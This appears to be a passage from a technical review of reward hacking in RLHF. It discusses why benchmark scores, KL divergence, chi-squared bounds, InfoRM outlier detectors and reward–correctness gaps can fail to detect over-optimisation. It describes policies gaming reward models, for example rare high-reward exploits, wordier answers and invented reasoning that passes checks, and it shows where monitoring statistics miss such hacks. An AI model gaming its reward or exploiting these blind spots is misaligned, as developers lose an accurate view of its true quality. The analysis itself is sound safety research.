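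The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three flipped-label models. The benchmark can identify a badly broken reward model, but among the other 14, higher scores tended to go with worse policies. The negative correlation depends heavily on the mismatched models, which the researchers included on purpose, so it is not an estimate for reward models in general. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among top reward models.

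For their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from several settings, which leaves out any decline after the peak. Even a strong correlation between benchmark scores and these results would therefore not show that the benchmark predicts over-optimisation. Reporting the later checkpoints as well, with their drift, would allow a direct test.

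## Warning signs measured during training

Developers can test a reward model's accuracy before training, but the policy has not yet found the responses that the reward model overrates. Several research groups have therefore looked for statistics that reveal over-optimisation during a run, in time to stop it or return to an earlier checkpoint. Such a statistic can miss a fall in true quality, or raise a false alarm when the policy is improving.

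### An image-generation run with a known date of failure

To test a warning sign, researchers need to know when the hacking began. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, a text-to-image model fine-tuned with four reward models. CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict which images people prefer. Human experts inspected the images and judged that hacking began at step 200. They traced it to HPS. Hacking HPS typically produces over-saturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.

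The team generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five checkpoints and tested three statistics for each reward: its mean, its standard deviation, and a KL divergence from a reference distribution. Since each reward has its own KL value, the divergence presumably compares distributions of scores, not of images.

| Step | Mean HPS | Mean CLIP | Spread of CLIP | KL for HPS | KL for CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
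| 100 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.043 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 200 (hacking begins) | 0.253 | 0.267 | 0.042 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| 300 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.032 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 0.230 | 0.192 | 0.025 | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 19.6 | 18.1 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that neither the mean nor the spread shows a clear abnormality when hacking begins. KL jumps at step 200, but for all four rewards at once, so the jump can't be used to tell which one is responsible.

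The mean scores gave some warning. The mean CLIP score fell by 45% between steps 100 and 500, which would have given a developer good reason to look at the images. But the decline was gradual, with no distinct change at step 200. The mean HPS score also fell, even though HPS was the reward being hacked, so a developer watching for a suspicious rise would not have seen one.

KL is a less reliable warning sign than the jump suggests. At step 300 it was back at or below its early level for three of the four rewards, though the hacking had not stopped. That dip may be a mistake in the data. A second set of results covers three prompts at step 300. For the first prompt, the mean rewards nearly match those in the table above for step 300, but the KL values are the ones listed above for step 400. With only 50 images, KL values near 20 nats also depend heavily on the model used for the tails of the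 reference distribution.

Differences between prompts can hide all of these changes. At step 300, the mean HPS ranged from 0.245 to 0.275 across the three prompts, a gap nearly three times as large as the amount it had fallen on a single prompt since step 100. Training uses new prompts at every step, so an ordinary training log mixes differences between prompts with changes over time. Scoring the same prompts at every checkpoint would separate the two. The experiment can't give a false-alarm rate, because it followed one prompt through one run and had no healthy run for comparison.

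Rewards that the policy is not trained on may give a clearer sign. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, all four rewards had changed little by step 100. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3% and ICT 6.2%, while HPS was down 2.8% and HP 4.4%. Ba and colleagues measure such disagreement by the share of images that beat the starting model's on every reward. After training on HPS alone, 88% of images scored higher on HPS, but only 8% improved on all four rewards, close to the 6% expected if each reward had an independent 50% chance of improving. Like reward-model ensembles, this check fails when all the models share the same mistake.

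For their own method, Ba and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect reward hacking. Every 100 steps, it compared new images with examples of how each reward model typically fails. It detected the HPS failure at step 200 and a CLIP failure at step 600, and each time the researchers dropped that reward and returned to the previous checkpoint. On 200 images labelled by experts, GPT-4o's judgments matched the experts' labels 90.5% of the time, and those of two open models matched 87.5% and 84% of the time. The researchers do not report how many of the mismatches were false alarms and how many were misses, which matters because the checks are repeated. If each check on a healthy run had an independent 9.5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The method also needs examples of each failure in advance, so it could miss a new kind of hack.

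### Why KL divergence can miss a hack

Suppose a reference policy writes a certain exploit in one response per million. The reward model gives the exploit 1,000 and ordinary responses about 0. If fine-tuning raises the exploit's share from $q = 10^{-6}$ to $a = 0.01$ and changes nothing else, the drift is

$$a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q} = 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

The mean reward rises by 10. In a run that has already drifted several nats for other reasons, nobody would notice another 0.08.

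The exploit behaves like the heavy-tailed errors that, as Kwa and colleagues prove, let reward rise without limit at almost no drift. Their proof gives the cost in general. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability, under the reference policy, of a reward above $t$. Raising that probability to $c/t$ adds at least about $c$ to the mean reward when $t$ is large, and it costs at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

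For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the drift required shrinks towards zero as the target reward becomes more extreme.

In the example, the spread of the reward would be a better warning sign than KL, because the exploit's contribution to the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 100. A developer would see this rise only if the sample contained an exploit, which happens 92% of the time with 256 responses but only 39% of the time with 50. Capping rewards at 5 would prevent unlimited gains but weaken this warning sign. The exploit would then add 0.05 to the mean reward, which is still far more than the KL penalty of 0.008 at $\beta = 0.1$.

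KL can't be used to detect reward hacking when a controller holds it at a target, as in the method of Ziegler and colleagues, because it stays steady whatever the policy learns. The penalty coefficient the controller applies may be more informative. Kwa and colleagues argue that a fixed KL limit can even encourage hacking. Once the average reward is high, a policy at the limit can earn more reward by making its exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other responses fall.

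The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, but that doesn't make KL a reliable alarm. One of their examples has true quality $V$ normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When $V$ lies between −1 and 1, the reward model adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Outside that range it makes no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Now let a policy keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold:

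| Threshold | Drift (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.34 |

True quality more than halves between 1 and 3 nats of KL, but the proxy reward and KL rise steadily throughout, as they would if the policy were improving. At high proxy-reward thresholds, most of the responses that pass are mediocre ones whose scores are inflated by errors, since errors don't inflate the scores of excellent responses.

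### Chi-squared divergence as a stricter measure

Another measure of drift, chi-squared divergence, gives much more weight to responses that the reference policy hardly ever wrote:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio. In the example, the exploit becomes 10,000 times as common, so each exploit counts as 9.2 in the KL average and as 10,000 in the chi-squared average. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, while the KL is 0.08 nats.

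Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to prove a lower limit on true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let $r$ be their correlation under that policy. The proxy reward can then be written as $rV + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$, where $V$ is the true reward and $E$ is an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with $V$. The trained policy can raise the average of $E$, but by no more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

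$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is truly better than the one it started from. This bound can be exact, as the exploit shows. Suppose the proxy equals true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, on every response except the exploit, whose true quality is average. The rare exploit doubles the proxy's variance under the reference policy, so $r = 0.71$. The proxy gain of 10 is then 7.07 standard deviations, and the subtracted term is $\sqrt{0.5\times 100} = 7.07$. The guaranteed gain is therefore zero, which matches the true gain.

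The guarantee assumes that $r$ is known, which requires true ratings for a sample of the reference policy's responses. It also assumes that the policy never writes anything the reference policy could not have written. A low guaranteed gain doesn't mean that the policy is hacking, because the guarantee allows for the worst error compatible with the correlation. The next table compares the guaranteed gain with the real gain when the error is independent noise. It uses $r = 0.9$, normally distributed rewards and a tilted policy, and gives gains in standard deviations.

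| KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Real gain with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| 2.0 | 53.6 | 2.0 | −1.32 | 1.80 |

Beyond about 1.4 nats nothing is guaranteed, although the policy is still improving. Chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so it is at least 22,000 for a policy that has drifted 10 nats. An alarm based on this formula would therefore sound in nearly every RLHF run. It would also warn only of a policy worse than its starting point, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking, so it would not cover a policy that is well past its peak but still better than at the start.

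Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate. A sample of 100 responses from the policy with the exploit contains one exploit on average, but 37% of such samples contain none, and the estimate from those would be about zero.

As a penalty during training, it performed about as well as KL. Laidlaw and colleagues ran an RLHF experiment in which a large reward model supplied the true reward, with five random seeds per setting:

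| Penalty | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Starting policy | 16.37 | |

The two penalties differ by less than the KL runs differ from each other, so the better evidence for chi-squared is its consistency across seeds. The comparison also uses the coefficient that scored best on the true reward for each penalty, and a developer would not have the true reward. That reward was also imperfect, and the researchers did not train a policy on it because they found that it too could be hacked under enough optimisation.

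Their other experiments show another way KL can miss a failure. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the original in each dosing decision, giving only slightly less insulin, yet over time move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Drift in individual actions shows very little of this change, so Laidlaw and colleagues measure drift in the situations that a policy reaches. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for systems that act over many steps.

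*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) adds chi-squared divergence to DPO by changing one line of the algorithm. It replaces DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Suppose fitting the data requires a reward gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the rejected response keeps its old probability. DPO has to make the preferred response 22,000 times as likely, while the modified loss needs a factor of only about 9. A few misleading comparisons therefore can't move the policy nearly as far.

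Their guarantee depends on single-policy concentrability, which means that the data must cover the responses of the good policy used as the standard of comparison, but not those of every policy that training might produce. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical. It offers a way to limit over-optimisation during training and was not designed to detect it.

### Detectors inside the reward model

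Other detectors ignore response probabilities and use the vectors that a reward model computes before it produces a score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which limits how much it can retain about each response. The model turns a response into a normal distribution over vectors $s$, draws one vector and computes the reward from it. Training maximises

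$$\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual objective of predicting which response people preferred. The second penalizes retaining information, so the model should discard whatever doesn't help with the prediction. The weight on this second term, $\beta$, is unrelated to the KL penalty on the policy.

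In this space of vectors, over-optimised policies produced many outliers, far from the responses of the supervised model. The Cluster Separation Index measures this by sorting the policy's responses into clusters and finding the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response from the supervised model. It weights each distance by the number of responses in the cluster:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i.$$

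If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If 30 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 4, the index rises to 155. The value depends on the number of responses and the scale of the vectors, so a threshold chosen for one reward model doesn't apply to another.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the index with a statistical test. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the supervised model's vectors, each new response has a squared Mahalanobis distance

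$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

If the supervised model's vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a known distribution, so we can compute a p-value for each response. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. An unchanged policy should score about 1% under any reward model of this type, which makes the new measure easier to interpret.

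To validate the idea, the team had GPT-4 identify hacked responses from four language models on 15 datasets. The hacked responses were outliers, while normal ones stayed close to those of the supervised model. The test covers a wide range of cases, but it depends on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 labels a hacked response as normal and the detector also fails to flag it, the validation will not count a miss.

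The detectors do not work with ordinary reward models. Miao and colleagues found no such outliers in reward models without the bottleneck, so a developer with a standard reward model would have to train a second one with the bottleneck just to monitor the run.

A large distance shows only that a response is unusual for the supervised model. If the vectors have 100 dimensions and a policy moves half a standard deviation in each, the test would flag about a quarter of its responses, even if every change was an improvement.

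The outlier check is likely to miss a hack that exploits a preference in the training labels. If people tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck lets it through. The supervised model already writes answers of many lengths, so a somewhat wordier policy may not produce outliers. The bottleneck is better suited to removing features unrelated to the labels.

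The 2025 work also uses the distance as a training penalty in place of the usual KL penalty. This may restrain hacking, but because the policy is then trained to keep the distance low, a low distance would be weaker evidence that it isn't hacking.

### The gap between reward and truth

On tasks with checkable answers, a developer can compare the reward with whether each answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this while using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The reward came from a much larger model that, without seeing the reference answer, estimated the probability that a final answer was correct. They calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then left the reward unchanged. An answer checker also graded all 256 answers at each step, but its grades did not affect training.

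The gap is the average reward minus the share of answers that are correct. Over 100 steps it stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the average reward remained slightly below the policy's accuracy. With a judge built on the same underlying model but whose score is read in the usual way, from its next-token probability, the gap was between −0.09 and −0.13. A constant gap does no harm in GRPO because GRPO compares answers to the same problem with one another. Hacking would appear as a gap that rises over time.

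Separate tests supported this reading. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer checker itself reached 76.9%, and training on a random reward reached 72.8%. The experiment used one random seed and one subject, and the company that built the judge wrote the paper. No hacking occurred, so the results can't show how soon the gap would have revealed it.

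Two results from Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments could raise false alarms. In the first, the average answer to MATH500 grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but it also grew to 1,049 tokens when the answer checker supplied the reward. The policy had therefore probably learned to reason at greater length, rather than to exploit length as Singhal and colleagues found. In the second, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of answers were correct. This gap of +0.11 arose because the judge was overconfident on hard problems. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout training, and accuracy on MATH500 still rose to 74.1%. Developers should therefore watch for changes in the gap instead of reacting to its size.

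The check covers only what the answer checker examines. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy can guess a correct final answer and then invent the reasoning. Such a response would earn a high reward and also pass the checker.

Open-ended tasks have no checker, and developers never directly observe the quality they care about. Ordinary reward scores also have no natural zero, so subtracting a human rating from them would be meaningless. The closest equivalent is to have the reward model predict how often people will prefer the policy's responses to a fixed set of baseline responses, and then have people make the same comparisons, as labellers did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

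The obstacle is the number of labels needed. To detect a change of 5 percentage points between two checkpoints at two standard errors, a developer needs about 800 human comparisons per checkpoint if the choices are split almost evenly. In the mathematics experiment, about 240 checked answers would be enough, and the checker supplied 256 at every step. Human comparisons would also miss any bias that the labellers share with the reward model, such as a bias towards flattery.
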